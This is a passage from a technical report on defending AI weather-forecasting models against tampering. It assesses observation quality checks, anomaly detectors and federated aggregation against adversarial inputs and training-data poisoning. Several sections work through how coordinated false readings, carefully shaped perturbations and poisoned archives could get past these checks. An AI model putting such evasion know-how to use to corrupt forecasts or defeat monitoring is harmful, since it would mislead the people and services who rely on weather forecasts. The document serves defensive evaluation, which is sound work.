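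ECMWF also compares observations with their neighbours at this stage, through down-weighting that it calls "a type of buddy check". If nearby stations support a value, the estimate moves towards it and its weight recovers; otherwise, the estimate stays away from it and its weight stays low. In the test on storm Martin, every pressure reading got at least 16% of its full weight, and the storm's analysed centre moved west to where the station readings indicated it was. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* also reports a positive effect overall compared with the previous method, which gave outliers almost no weight.

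An attacker who controls the neighbours gets the same benefit. Suppose 20 stations of equal quality measure the same temperature, and the attacker adds 10 °C to every reading. Each reading is then 4.5 standard errors from the background, so all of them pass even the strict check. Their combined weight is 20/24, so the estimate rises by 8.3 °C. Every reading is then only 1.7 °C from the estimate and keeps its full weight.

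Agreement between stations is good evidence when their errors are independent, which is usually true of broken instruments but not of changes made by one attacker. Thinning helps a little. ECMWF keeps only one surface report per box of about 17 km, so several falsified stations in the same town would count as one. Thinning helps less against a satellite operator, whose instrument supplies neighbouring values over a whole region.

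### Long-term monitoring

A station that is slightly wrong every day can pass each of these checks, so weather centres also keep statistics on every instrument. ECMWF maintains a monthly blocklist of stations whose recent reports were too noisy or biased compared with the background, and excludes them before the background check. *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (2014) describes a second system, which warns staff of sudden changes in the quality or availability of data. ECMWF introduced this system for satellite data in 2008 and extended it to measurements from stations and other local instruments about five years later.

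ECMWF corrects many steady errors instead of excluding the instrument. For surface pressure, it calculates each station's average departure from the background over the past 14 days and subtracts it if it exceeds a threshold. For land stations, the threshold is 1.2 hPa at latitudes below 40 degrees, rising to 1.7 hPa at the poles. For satellites, the assimilation system estimates corrections for each group of data along with the weather. It would therefore tend to treat a uniform shift in one satellite channel as instrument bias and would gradually remove much of it.

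Short manipulations are harder to find this way. If two of a station's 336 hourly reports over 14 days are off by 5 hPa, a simple average moves by only 0.03 hPa. ECMWF's average is designed to ignore outliers, so it would move even less. That makes the correction more reliable but does not help detect the two false reports.

### The Charles de Gaulle readings

In April 2026, somebody apparently tampered with the weather station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport for money. Its thermometer recorded sudden rises of 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, according to GMT8 Press (2026). On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9 °C when the reading jumped to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. Users of Polymarket, a betting platform, had bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and one won more than $21,000. Insurance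 Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the total staked on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for April.

Members of a French weather association, outside the national weather service, noticed the spikes by chance and suspected betting fraud. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) also reported this allegation. Technicians from the national service, Météo-France, examined the sensor data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police, which it confirmed publicly on 23 April, 17 days after the first spike and 8 days after the second. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on the sensor data. The method was still a matter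 of speculation at that time, and *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (Michigan Public, 2026) mentioned a hair dryer and a lighter among the suggestions.

The tampering was aimed at a bet, and none of these reports describes an effect on a forecast. ECMWF's background check might well have accepted the reading, because a false increase of 5 °C is only 2.2 standard errors under the errors assumed in the temperature example. The reading would affect the estimate only if the station reported during those few minutes. It would then raise the estimate by 1.0 °C if the station stood alone, or by 0.2 °C if 19 unaltered stations measured the same true temperature.

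The spike was conspicuous because temperatures rarely rise by 5 °C in 12 minutes on a spring evening and then quickly drop back. A program that compares successive readings could have flagged it at once, and nearby thermometers could have confirmed the suspicion. The case shows that crude tampering at one station is easy to recognise in the right record, but that days or weeks can pass before an agency confirms it. By then, any forecast based on the data is obsolete.

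### Small changes across many values

The changes in the GenCast attack were far smaller, probably around 0.07 °C at a typical grid point if the background error is 1 °C. To move the estimate that much, the lone station in the temperature example would have to be wrong by 0.35 °C, which is 0.16 standard errors, or about one thirty-second of the strict limit. A centre that tightened its limit to that value would also reject almost nine out of ten unmanipulated readings, because ordinary errors are usually larger.

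Averaging many values can reveal a change that no single value shows. If 1,000 stations with independent errors all read 0.35 °C too high, the standard error of their average departure is 2.24/√1000 ≈ 0.07 °C, so the shift is five times the standard error and easy to detect. ECMWF already uses a test of this kind for scatterometers. It measures how far the radar echoes are from any that a real wind could produce, averages this misfit over a time slot, and treats all the data in the slot as suspect if the average exceeds about 1.5 times its usual value.

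An attacker can choose a pattern that avoids such a test. The perturbations in the GenCast study had to average zero over the grid, so they raised some values and lowered others. A defender would need to know the pattern to add up the changes with the right signs, and only the attacker knows it.

The spread of the departures may also reveal an attack. Independent changes of 0.16 standard errors increase the spread by about 1.2%. With 100,000 independent readings, chance alone changes the measured spread by only about 0.2%, so the increase would be visible if nothing else varied. But the spread also changes with the weather, and if it normally varies by several per cent from day to day, that variation would hide the attack. Comparing instruments that observe the same air at the same time would remove some of the variation, provided the attacker controls only one of them.

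The background is not a fully independent reference either. If earlier false values have shifted it, later ones lie closer to it and look more normal. Since May 2026, ECMWF has also repeated the screening several times within one assimilation, comparing the data with the latest estimate each time. This lets the system use observations that arrive late. However, false values from the first round could shift the estimate enough to bring later false values within the limits, though unaltered observations would counteract this.

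### Machine-learned checks

The checks described so far use fixed rules and limits set by experts. A machine-learned check instead learns from past observations how to make its decision, and the archives contain suitable training data. ECMWF stores each observation's departure from the background and the reasons for any rejection. For data that go through its variational quality control, it also stores the calculated probability of a gross error.

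One option is to train a classifier on these past decisions. It could combine clues that the rules check separately, but it would also learn the rules' mistakes. If trained on the decisions about storm Martin, for example, it would learn to treat correct readings near the centre of a violent storm as errors. Another option is to train a model to predict a station's next reading from its own recent values and those of its neighbours, and then flag readings far from the prediction. This method needs no record of past faults and suits stuck sensors, sudden jumps and gradual drift away from the neighbours. A jump like the one at Charles de Gaulle should be among the easier cases.

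A better prediction also allows a tighter limit. If the typical difference between prediction and reading fell from 2.24 to 0.5 °C, a limit of five standard errors would fall from 11.2 to 2.5 °C. The new limit would still be seven times the 0.35 °C in the example above, so greater accuracy alone would not expose the attack.

A detector's success at catching faulty instruments is a poor guide to its performance against an attacker, because faults don't adapt to the detector, while an attacker who has a copy of it can test changes in private until they pass. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 60,000 alarms a day on the roughly 60 million quality-controlled observations that ECMWF makes available daily. The system could discard the flagged values automatically with little loss, except in a storm, but staff could not investigate that many.

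### Forecasts made directly from observations

Models that forecast directly from observations, such as ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP, skip data assimilation, the stage at which several of these checks take place. Such a model would keep the checks of format, position and climatological limits, which need no forecast according to ECMWF's description of its present system. It would lose the background check, which does need a forecast, and the down-weighting of doubtful values, which is part of the assimilation itself. The monthly blocklist would remain available only as long as ECMWF continued to compare stations with a background.

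The main change for an attacker is that the observations become the model's input, so the attacker no longer has to guess the analysis. If the model's weights are public, the attacker could use a gradient to find how each observation affects the forecast. Changes to the observations would no longer have to survive assimilation, and the formula that limits a false temperature to 11 °C in the example would no longer apply. Because direct forecasts are fast, there is also less time to notice a problem.

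Direct models may have some protection of their own. Their training data contain ordinary faults, so a network may learn to give little weight to a value that conflicts with the values around it. Like the Huber norm, this would help against isolated errors but much less against false values that agree with one another. An attacker who controls only one satellite also cannot alter the other inputs.

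A weather centre could restore the background check without restoring assimilation. It would use a recent forecast from another model to calculate what each instrument should have measured, then remove observations too far from those values before running the direct model. This should add little computation, since ECMWF describes observation processing as taking little computation in its current system. Where possible, the comparison forecast should come from a model with different inputs. If the direct model supplied its own background, false observations that had influenced one forecast would make similar observations look normal in the next.

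## Anomaly detection on the assembled input

Once data assimilation has finished, a weather centre can test all the values on the grid together instead of one observation at a time. It can do this with an anomaly detector, which flags inputs that look unlike normal ones. Two studies have tried such detectors on attacks against weather models. In one, a test of total variance missed about 97% of the attacks that made GenCast forecast extreme wind or heat. In the other, three general-purpose detectors either missed most of the altered inputs or, on the most likely reading of the results, flagged 30 to 50% of the unaltered ones. Both studies used simple detectors, so they don't show how well a detector designed for this task would do.

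### A test of total variance

Imgrund and colleagues treated the analysis as the true state of the atmosphere plus random errors. They assumed that these errors average zero, follow a bell curve and have a variance σ² that never changes and that the defender knows exactly. An attack adds noise with variance ε², so the total variance rises to σ² + ε². The chi-square test checks whether the measured variance is higher than chance would explain:

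T = (N − 1) s² / σ²

N is the number of values and s² is the measured variance of their errors. With five million independent values and no attack, T averages about 5,000,000, with a standard deviation of √(2N), or about 3,160. The centre raises an alarm when T exceeds a chosen threshold.

If the attacker's noise is r times as large as the natural error, T rises by about Nr² on average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rise in standard errors:

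shift = r² √(N/2)

For r = 0.25%, T rises by about 31, or 0.01 standard errors, which is too little to detect. A rise of 3 standard errors requires an r of about 4.4%. The rise is proportional to the square of r, so doubling the noise quadruples the rise.

Imgrund and colleagues applied the test to their own attack and to two older ones, AdvDM and DP-Attacker. For each attack, they estimated the smallest noise that would produce an extreme forecast, even if it exceeded their noise budget, and then calculated the chance that the test would detect it.

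| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The results also support reading the study's 0.25% limit as allowing noise of about 7% of the background error, rather than 0.25%. Under the smaller reading, any attack within the limit would shift T by at most 0.01 standard errors, so the test would flag altered inputs about as often as untouched ones. A single threshold could not then produce flag rates of 3% for wind and 0.2% for rain, but it can under the larger reading.

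### How the result depends on the false-alarm rate

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a centre can detect every attack by flagging every analysis. Imgrund and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

If the same threshold was used for all three quantities, the published figures set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Extra noise can only make this test more likely to raise an alarm, so the rate was at most the 0.20% found for rain. With four analyses a day, or 1,460 a year, that is at most about three false alarms a year.

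The actual rate was probably much lower. On the larger reading, the average noise needed for an extreme was about r = 4.0% for wind and temperature and 3.2% for rain, which gives shifts of 2.5 and 1.6 standard errors. A threshold of about 4.4 standard errors would then reproduce the published detection rates of 3% and 0.2%, and would cause less than one false alarm per hundred years. This estimate is rough because it averages the noise over sites that differed, but it suggests that the study used an extremely strict detection threshold. The next table shows what the same ideal test would achieve with lower thresholds.

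| Threshold, in standard errors | False alarms per year | Wind and temperature attacks detected | Rain attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.008 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 3.0 | 2 | 32% | 8% |
| 2.33 | 15 | 58% | 23% |
| 1.64 | 73 | 81% | 47% |

A weather service might well accept two or even fifteen false alarms a year. Under the study's assumptions, it would then detect a substantial share of the attacks on wind and temperature.

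The low detection rates also apply only to the weakest attacks that produced an extreme. The attack behind the study's most striking result, an average increase of 30.7 m/s in forecast wind, used the full noise budget of 0.25%. That much noise shifts T by 7.9 standard errors, so the ideal test would detect it more than 99.9% of the time, even with the strict threshold.

An attacker who has to sustain an attack also gives the detector more chances to find it. If the attack lasted two days, a centre could combine eight analyses. If their errors were independent, the shift for wind would grow from 2.5 to 2.5 × √8 ≈ 7.1 standard errors. The real gain would be smaller, because each background carries some of the errors into the next analysis. An attacker might reduce it further by spreading smaller changes over the two days.

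### Correlated errors and unknown variance

Two of the study's assumptions make the variance test look much better than it would be in practice. The first table of this section is based on independent errors, but if an analysis is too warm at one grid point, it is usually too warm at the next one as well. Neighbouring values then repeat much of the same information, and the effective number of independent values is

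N_eff = N² / (sum of all squared correlations ρᵢⱼ²)

where the sum runs over every pair of values, including each value paired with itself. If all errors are independent, only those N self-pairs count and N_eff = N. If the values instead form groups of 100 with identical errors, the sum is 100N and N_eff is N/100. The noise needed for a shift of 3 standard errors then rises as follows.

| Values sharing the same error | Effective number of values | Noise needed, relative to natural error |
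|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000,000 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 24% |

The required noise grows only with the fourth root of the group size, but it soon exceeds the attacker's 7% limit. With groups of 100, even an attack that used the full 7% would shift the test by only 0.8 standard errors.

Uncertainty about the natural variance also makes attacks harder to detect. The attacks on wind and temperature raise the total variance by about 0.16%, and an attack using the full budget raises it by 0.5%. If the natural error variance changes by 1% from day to day, neither increase can be distinguished from that variation. An attacker would have to add noise of √0.03 ≈ 17% of the natural error to raise the variance by three times the daily variation. More data would not make smaller attacks easier to detect. Imgrund and colleagues note that the variances are neither constant nor precisely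 known.

The defender also cannot measure the errors directly, because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere. A centre can only compare the analysis with something else, such as the background, which has errors of its own. The study acknowledges that its test is not feasible in practice. Its conclusion that a test of total variance would not protect a weather centre is therefore sound, although this infeasibility is a better reason for it than the detection rates of 3% and 0.2%.

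### What total variance leaves out

The study also concludes that statistical detection in general is not viable. It calls its test a best case for the defender, but the test is a best case only in what the defender knows about the size of the errors. It adds up the squared errors and ignores where the errors are, how they are arranged and whether they matter for the forecast.

A test that uses the spatial arrangement of the values can exploit the correlation between neighbouring errors to detect manipulation. Suppose that the temperature errors at two neighbouring points each have a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.99. The difference between the two errors then has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14 °C. If an attacker raises one temperature by 0.07 °C and lowers the other by 0.07 °C, each value changes by only 7% of the standard deviation of its error, but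 the difference changes by a full standard deviation. If the attacker did this to 1,000 independent pairs, the variance of the differences would double, a shift of about 22 standard errors. Raising both temperatures by 0.07 °C would leave the difference unchanged, so this kind of test detects changes that vary sharply between neighbouring points but misses smooth ones.

Imgrund and colleagues limited only the mean and standard deviation of the noise in each variable. The noise did not have to resemble the natural pattern of errors, so a test that uses correlations might have detected much more of it. An attacker who expected such a test could restrict the search to smoother patterns, but this would probably weaken the attack. The researchers measured neither the test's detection rate nor how much the restriction would weaken the attack.

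A defender can also use the model's gradient, as an attacker does. They multiply each departure of the analysis from the background by its weight in a chosen forecast quantity, such as rain over one city, and add up the results. In the simple linear model used earlier, an attack matched to those weights shifts the sum by r√N standard errors instead of r²√(N/2). With five million independent values and r = 4%, the shift is about 89 standard errors instead of 2.5.

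The real advantage would be far smaller. In a linear model, this weighted sum is the difference between the forecast from the analysis and the forecast from the background. The test therefore raises an alarm when new data change a forecast much more than usual. If the rain forecast for a city normally changes by 5 mm from one analysis to the next, an attack that adds 50 mm stands out, but so does a genuine storm that satellites have just observed properly for the first time. Staff could use the test to choose which forecasts to examine, but it could not distinguish an attack from an improvement in the observations.

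The version of the study published in October 2025 is more cautious than the first, from April. Imgrund and colleagues added that other ways of modelling the errors might improve detection, and that physical inconsistencies could reveal a perturbation because their attack did not enforce physical relationships. They also warned that extreme weather is "anomalous by definition". A detector that has learned normal weather patterns may raise most of its false alarms during violent storms, when a delayed or withdrawn forecast does the most harm.

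### Three general-purpose detectors

The 2026 version of *FABLE* tested detectors on deliberately altered inputs. Deng and colleagues used their single-variable version of FourCastNet, which here forecast near-surface temperature from 12 six-hourly maps with 2,048 grid points each. They tried to change the forecast about a day and a half ahead by 9 to 10 °C at a random place, and by less in the surrounding area. Each attack method produced 3,000 altered inputs from 60 unaltered ones.

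Before running the detectors, the researchers used a wavelet transform to split every input into broad patterns and fine detail, and summarised each component in a few statistics. The simplest wavelet replaces two neighbouring values with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, so temperatures of 14 and 16 °C become 21.2 and −1.4. The sums describe the broad pattern and the differences the detail, where a small alteration may be easier to see.

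Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few combinations of features that account for most of the variation among normal inputs. The detector reconstructs each new input from those combinations alone and flags it if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. If two features normally rise and fall together with nearly equal values, the pair (15, 15.2) is reconstructed almost exactly, while (15, 18) has an error of 3/√2 ≈ 2.1.

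An isolation forest picks a feature at random, cuts the inputs at a random value and repeats this until each input is alone. Unusual inputs need fewer cuts. Among the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, a single random cut between 10 and 30 has an 85% chance of isolating the 30, while isolating the 12 always takes at least two cuts. The detector averages the number of cuts each input needs over many random trees and flags inputs with a low average.

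Local outlier factor compares an input's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. A ratio near 1 is normal. If the distances are 2 and 0.5, the ratio is about 4 and the input is suspect.

Recall is the share of altered inputs that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that an attacker had altered. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives recall, precision and F1, in that order. Each average change per temperature value is the study's standardised figure multiplied by the data's standard deviation of 21 °C.

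| Attack | Average change | PCA | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.2 °C | 7% / 66% / 0.12 | 95% / 65% / 0.77 | 53% / 64% / 0.58 |
| ALA | 0.4 °C | 9% / 73% / 0.16 | 97% / 66% / 0.78 | 58% / 66% / 0.62 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.4 °C | 12% / 78% / 0.21 | 98% / 66% / 0.79 | 60% / 67% / 0.63 |
| STPGD | 0.5 °C | 14% / 81% / 0.25 | 94% / 65% / 0.77 | 62% / 68% / 0.65 |
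| One-step attack | 2.1 °C | 36% / 91% / 0.51 | 100% / 67% / 0.80 | 94% / 76% / 0.84 |
| Random noise | 3.6 °C | 100% / 97% / 0.98 | 100% / 67% / 0.80 | 100% / 77% / 0.87 |

All three detectors found the random noise, which was large and did little to steer the forecast. They did worse on the attacks that steered it successfully. FABLE was the hardest attack to detect overall, but it missed its target forecast by a total of 3.0 standardised units, compared with less than 1 for ALA and TAAOWPF.

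#### From precision to false alarms

A recall of 95% looks impressive until one works out the false alarms. The false-alarm rate follows from precision and recall if the numbers of altered and untouched inputs are known:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (altered inputs / untouched inputs)

Deng and colleagues do not state the ratio of altered to untouched inputs used for the detectors. It cannot have been 3,000 to 60, because an isolation forest that found 95% of the altered inputs would then have had a precision of at least 98%, even if it had flagged every untouched input, and the reported precision was 65%. Equal numbers are the most natural assumption, and they give the following rates for the FABLE attack.

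| Detector | Altered inputs flagged | Untouched inputs flagged | False alarms per year at four analyses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 95% | about 50% | about 750 |
| Local outlier factor | 53% | about 30% | about 435 |
| PCA | 7% | about 4% | about 50 |

The other five attacks give almost the same false-alarm rates, as expected if each detector kept the same threshold throughout. The rates would be lower if the researchers used more untouched than altered inputs, but even at a ratio of ten to one, the isolation forest would raise about 75 false alarms a year.

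With equal numbers, the isolation forest raises two false alarms a day. If an attacker altered one analysis a year, staff would have to find it among about 750 false alarms. PCA raises one false alarm a week, but would have a 93% chance of missing that attack.

Deng and colleagues conclude that detection requires more sophisticated techniques such as isolation forests. Their figures support this only weakly, because the three detectors ran at very different false-alarm rates. If a centre used the isolation forest and ignored a random 93% of its alarms, it would detect about 7% of the altered inputs and flag about 4% of the untouched ones, as PCA did. The F1 score does not reflect this problem. With equal numbers of altered and untouched inputs, a program that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67, not far below the isolation forest's 0.77.

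A fair comparison would set every detector to the same tolerable false-alarm rate, such as one a month (0.8% of analyses). The study could not have measured a rate that low with 60 untouched inputs, because one false alarm would be 1.7% of them. Forty years of reanalysis at four states a day would supply about 58,000 untouched inputs, enough to measure the rate well and to see whether false alarms coincide with storms.

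Operational models might be easier or harder to protect than this test suggests. The test input had about 25,000 values of one variable, whereas a full analysis has millions of values in dozens of related variables. The larger input gives a detector more relationships to check, but it also lets an attacker achieve the same effect with much smaller changes to each value.

### Monitoring for shifts and implausible states

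Mahendran and colleagues recommend that weather centres monitor the data entering their models for shifts in the distribution of values, outliers and missing values. They also suggest checking whether the data are physically plausible, by comparing them with earlier states and comparing individual stations with the wider weather situation. They report no tests of these proposals and concede that some attacks could in theory bypass common monitoring, but argue that monitoring would still restrict what attackers can do.

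#### Shifts in the distribution

Distribution tests compare today's values with a reference set. In the usual workflow described by Schmidt and colleagues, operators first watch summary statistics, such as the mean, the variance and the number of values within certain limits. For small data sets, they can add a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For large data sets, Schmidt and colleagues consider the Wasserstein distance more robust. It measures how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

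These methods suit gradual drift or a change in the assimilation system, such as the ECMWF upgrade that raised the older AIFS model's temperature errors. They are much less suited to detecting a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. Temperatures over the globe have a standard deviation of about 21 °C, so independent noise of 0.07 °C barely changes their distribution. If the temperatures followed a bell curve, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions with and without the noise would be about 0.0000013. With 65,160 grid points and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects only gaps above about 0.005, some 4,000 times larger. The Wasserstein distance would be less than 0.0001 °C, far below the ordinary change from one day to the next.

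Distribution tests also ignore location. If someone swapped the temperatures of Oslo and Rome, the collection of values would stay the same and neither test would detect the change. Testing departures from the background instead of raw values would make the tests much more sensitive by removing most of the natural variation, but the centre would then face the same uncertain and correlated errors as in the variance test.

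#### Physical plausibility

Plausibility checks use relationships that hold in any real atmosphere. In one of the simplest, the thickness of a layer of air between two pressure levels depends on its average temperature, because warm air takes up more room:

thickness = 29.3 × T × ln(p₁ / p₂)

Thickness is in metres, T is the layer's average temperature in kelvin (adjusted slightly for moisture), and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top. Between 1,000 and 500 hPa, each degree of warming adds about 20 m to the thickness. If an attacker warms the whole layer by 0.07 °C but leaves the heights of the pressure levels unchanged, the thickness calculated from the temperature will be 1.4 m greater than the thickness calculated from those heights.

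Whether a centre can detect a 1.4 m discrepancy depends on how closely untouched analyses follow the rule once they are on the model's grid. Suppose they typically miss it by 3 m, these misses are independent, and the attacker warms some of the 65,160 columns by 0.07 °C and cools the rest by the same amount. The variance test formula then gives a shift of about 39 standard errors. If the typical miss is 15 m, the shift is only 1.6 standard errors. A centre could easily measure the natural mismatch from its archive to find out whether the check is worth developing. Imgrund and colleagues caution that natural data also violate physical constraints to some extent because of measurement errors.

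The result would also depend on where the attacker made the changes. The GenCast experiments altered the finished grid, and nothing restored the balance between the variables afterwards. A satellite operator's changes would first pass through data assimilation, which Schmidt and colleagues say is meant to produce a physically consistent estimate. Assimilation would therefore probably remove many of the inconsistencies that plausibility checks are meant to detect, so these checks should work better against an intruder who edits the analysis than against one who falsifies measurements. However, an attacker whose changes must pass through assimilation has fewer patterns to choose from.

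The *FABLE* study gives some indirect evidence on whether attacked inputs remain spatially plausible. Deng and colleagues measured how much each attack changed Moran's I, a statistic that is close to 1 when neighbouring values are alike and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On the global temperature maps, FABLE and the other three multi-step attacks changed it by about 0.002, compared with 0.04 for random noise. On daily temperatures over North America, with a different forecasting model, the same four attacks changed it by 0.05 to 0.07. A smoothness check might detect the larger change, depending on how much the statistic varies between ordinary days, which the study does not report.

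#### Comparison with earlier states

An analysis should resemble the background, the short forecast that led up to it. Centres already make most of this comparison one observation at a time, but they can also check the complete difference between the two for an unusual pattern or an unusually large effect on the forecast, as in the gradient test.

The comparison also continues after the forecast goes out. If a false analysis makes the model predict a storm, later observations will show that no storm developed. This could expose an attack within hours or days and prevent the attacker from repeating it, but people may already have acted on the first false forecast.

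Anand and Pappas tested a detector of this type on hourly electricity use. It raised an alarm when a 12-hour forecast differed from actual consumption by more than a set limit. The limit they chose caused two or three false alarms a year. An attacker who stayed within it could still raise the average forecast error from 46 to 108 units. This follows almost directly from the rule, because their limit of 400 units on the total difference allows an average error of at most 400/√12 ≈ 115 per hour. The limit therefore caps the error an attacker can cause without later being noticed, but the operator learns of a larger error only after the 12 hours have begun to pass.

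### Attackers who know the detector

Detection rates measured on existing attacks apply only when attackers ignore the detector. The attacks in the *FABLE* study were not designed to evade the three detectors, so the isolation forest's recall of 95% would probably be lower against an attacker who tried to evade it.

Attackers could also make less visible changes. In a separate experiment on North American temperatures, Deng and colleagues increased the penalty on large changes to the input. This made the average change more than 20 times smaller, but increased the total difference between the resulting forecast and the attacker's chosen one from 0.39 to 0.57 standardised units. They did not test any detectors on these smaller changes.

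By contrast, Anand and Pappas assume that the attacker knows the forecasting model, the detector, its threshold, the accepted false-alarm rate and the historical data. They acknowledge that real attackers may know less, but a defence that holds under these assumptions does not depend on secrecy. Assuming a well-informed attacker is sensible for weather forecasting, where model weights are public and centres document their checks in detail. Mahendran and colleagues note that published information about error detection can help attackers, though they would usually still need to break into a system to use it.

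Under these assumptions, a detector is best judged by how much damage an attacker can still do without raising the number of alarms. Anand and Pappas measured this for a model that forecasts electricity use. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. It raised an alarm when the rebuilt series differed too much from the original. With a threshold that caused four or five false alarms a month, the attacker could increase the average error nearly fivefold, from 46 to 225 units, even though the forecasting model had been adversarially trained.

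They nevertheless rate the autoencoder above the detector that compares forecasts with later consumption, because the attacker caused about a quarter less error against it per unit of change to the data. An operator would care more about the total undetected error, which was 225 units with the autoencoder and 108 with the other detector. The autoencoder also raised far more false alarms. Its one important advantage is that it examines the input, so it can raise an alarm before anyone uses the forecast.

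The ideal variance test shows how such an evaluation would work for GenCast. With a threshold of 3 standard errors, the centre gets about two false alarms a year. An attacker who accepts at most a 5% risk of detection must keep the shift below about 1.36 standard errors, which limits the noise to 2.9% of the background error. Attacks on extreme wind and temperature needed 4.0% on average, and those on rain roughly 3.2%, so the test would prevent many of them, although the most sensitive places would remain exposed. However, if the natural variance changes by 1% from day to day, the attacker can use noise of up to about 12%. This is well above the maximum the study allowed, so the test would prevent none of its attacks.

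Detection and robust training could also strengthen each other. If a more robust model doubled the noise an attacker needs to produce a false wind forecast, the shift in the ideal test would rise from 2.5 to 10 standard errors, and detection would be almost certain. Researchers would have to test the two together, against an attacker who tries to both mislead the model and avoid the detector.

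## Defences against altered training data

Anomaly detectors check the input to the current forecast, so they offer no protection if someone has altered the model's training data. The fault is then in the model's weights, and the input can be genuine. Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni measured how such data poisoning affects temperature forecasts in a simulated network of nine institutions. The one defence they tested stopped a uniform bias but failed against a local one. Most operational AI weather models instead learn from large central archives, where the main defences available are careful record-keeping and comparison with other data.

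### How an altered archive changes a model

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the outcomes that followed similar states. If a share q of those outcomes is too high by an amount b, the forecast becomes

f(x) = ȳ(x) + q × b

where ȳ(x) is the average of the true outcomes. Adding 2 °C to a random 1% of all archived temperatures would therefore raise the forecasts by only 0.02 °C. For rare weather, however, q is the share among similar situations, not the share of the whole archive. Suppose an archive contains 200 cases of a rare type of storm, and an attacker raises the central pressure by 20 hPa in 150 of them. The model would then forecast such storms 15 hPa too weak, although the attacker changed only a tiny part of the archive.

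A model can score well overall and still have a fault caused by its training data, as an experiment unrelated to attacks showed. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, with and without the states that contained strong tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 and above). Leaving these states out removed a quarter of the training data. The model's scores for global weather and cyclone tracks hardly changed, but it could no longer forecast the intensity of the 20 Category 5 storms in the test years. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, its predicted central pressure never fell below 980 hPa, whereas Sun and colleagues give the ERA5 value as 960 hPa. Removing a random quarter of the data while keeping the strong storms did not cause this loss of skill.

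The model performed better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, because it could learn from storms elsewhere. An attacker who altered the storms of a single region might therefore achieve less than the formula suggests. Deleting a quarter of an archive would also be obvious. Weakening the storms instead would be harder to notice, but the researchers did not test this.

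To look for faults caused by altered training data, developers can score a model separately on rare extreme events. The test data should come from a source the attacker could not reach. For example, if an attacker weakens the storms in an archive that supplies both training and test data, the model's forecasts of weak storms will match the test data, and the test will miss the fault.

### Why live inputs are the easier target

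Mahendran and colleagues distinguish two aims of data poisoning: making a model worse in general, and teaching it false relationships so that it predicts extreme events that do not happen or misses real ones. They call the attack "quite impractical" because it needs write access, affects only future models and targets well-documented records.

Fifteen months passed between the first and second operational versions of AIFS, so an attacker could not use poisoning to falsify the forecast of a particular storm. But once a poisoned model is in service, the fault can affect every forecast until the next version replaces it, with no further intrusion. Poisoning therefore suits an attacker who wants a lasting bias, for example in forecasts of wind power.

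Alterations would be easy to detect only if somebody compared the data with a trusted original. Developers usually download an archive, select variables and convert the files before training, and a change to this working copy leaves the public archive intact. A change to the public archive itself would affect far more models. According to *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026), most leading AI weather models were trained or fine-tuned on the ERA5 archive.

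Mahendran and colleagues make an exception for continuous retraining, which shortens the delay and leaves less time to check new data. Even then, a short attack on live inputs would have little effect on later training. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS on seven years of operational analyses, about 10,000 at four a day. If an attacker had made eight of them 2 °C too warm, the average forecast temperature would have risen by less than 0.002 °C. A bias that lasted for months, or one confined to a rare type of weather, would matter more.

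### Joint training without shared data

In federated learning, several institutions train one model without showing each other their data. A central server sends all participants the same weights. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns the new weights. The server then averages them and starts another round. Researchers have tried the method for short-range rain forecasts from radar and for wind power.

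Poisoning is easier in federated learning because an attacker needs access to only one participant. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) adds that participants cannot see each other's data or training. The server cannot inspect the data either, so its main defence is robust aggregation, which combines the returned weights in a way that limits any one participant's influence.

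#### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean is a simple form of robust aggregation. For each weight in the network, the server sorts the values it has received, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. If five weather services each return one value and the server discards one at each end, it averages the middle three.

| Case | Values returned | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
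| Similar values, one crude falsification | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, **9.0** | 2.60 | 1.03 |
| Regional differences, no attack | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regional differences, one modest falsification | 0.2, 1.0, **1.3**, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.14 | 1.23 |

In the first case, the trimmed mean removes the crude outlier. In the last case, a service has falsified the temperatures of a single valley in its training data, raising the service's value from 0.6 to 1.3. The new value lies well within the natural range, so the server keeps it. The false value moves the trimmed mean further than the plain mean, because the trimmed mean averages three values instead of five. This is more likely with weather data, since models trained in different climates have different weights even when nobody has altered the data.

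#### The experiment with nine participants

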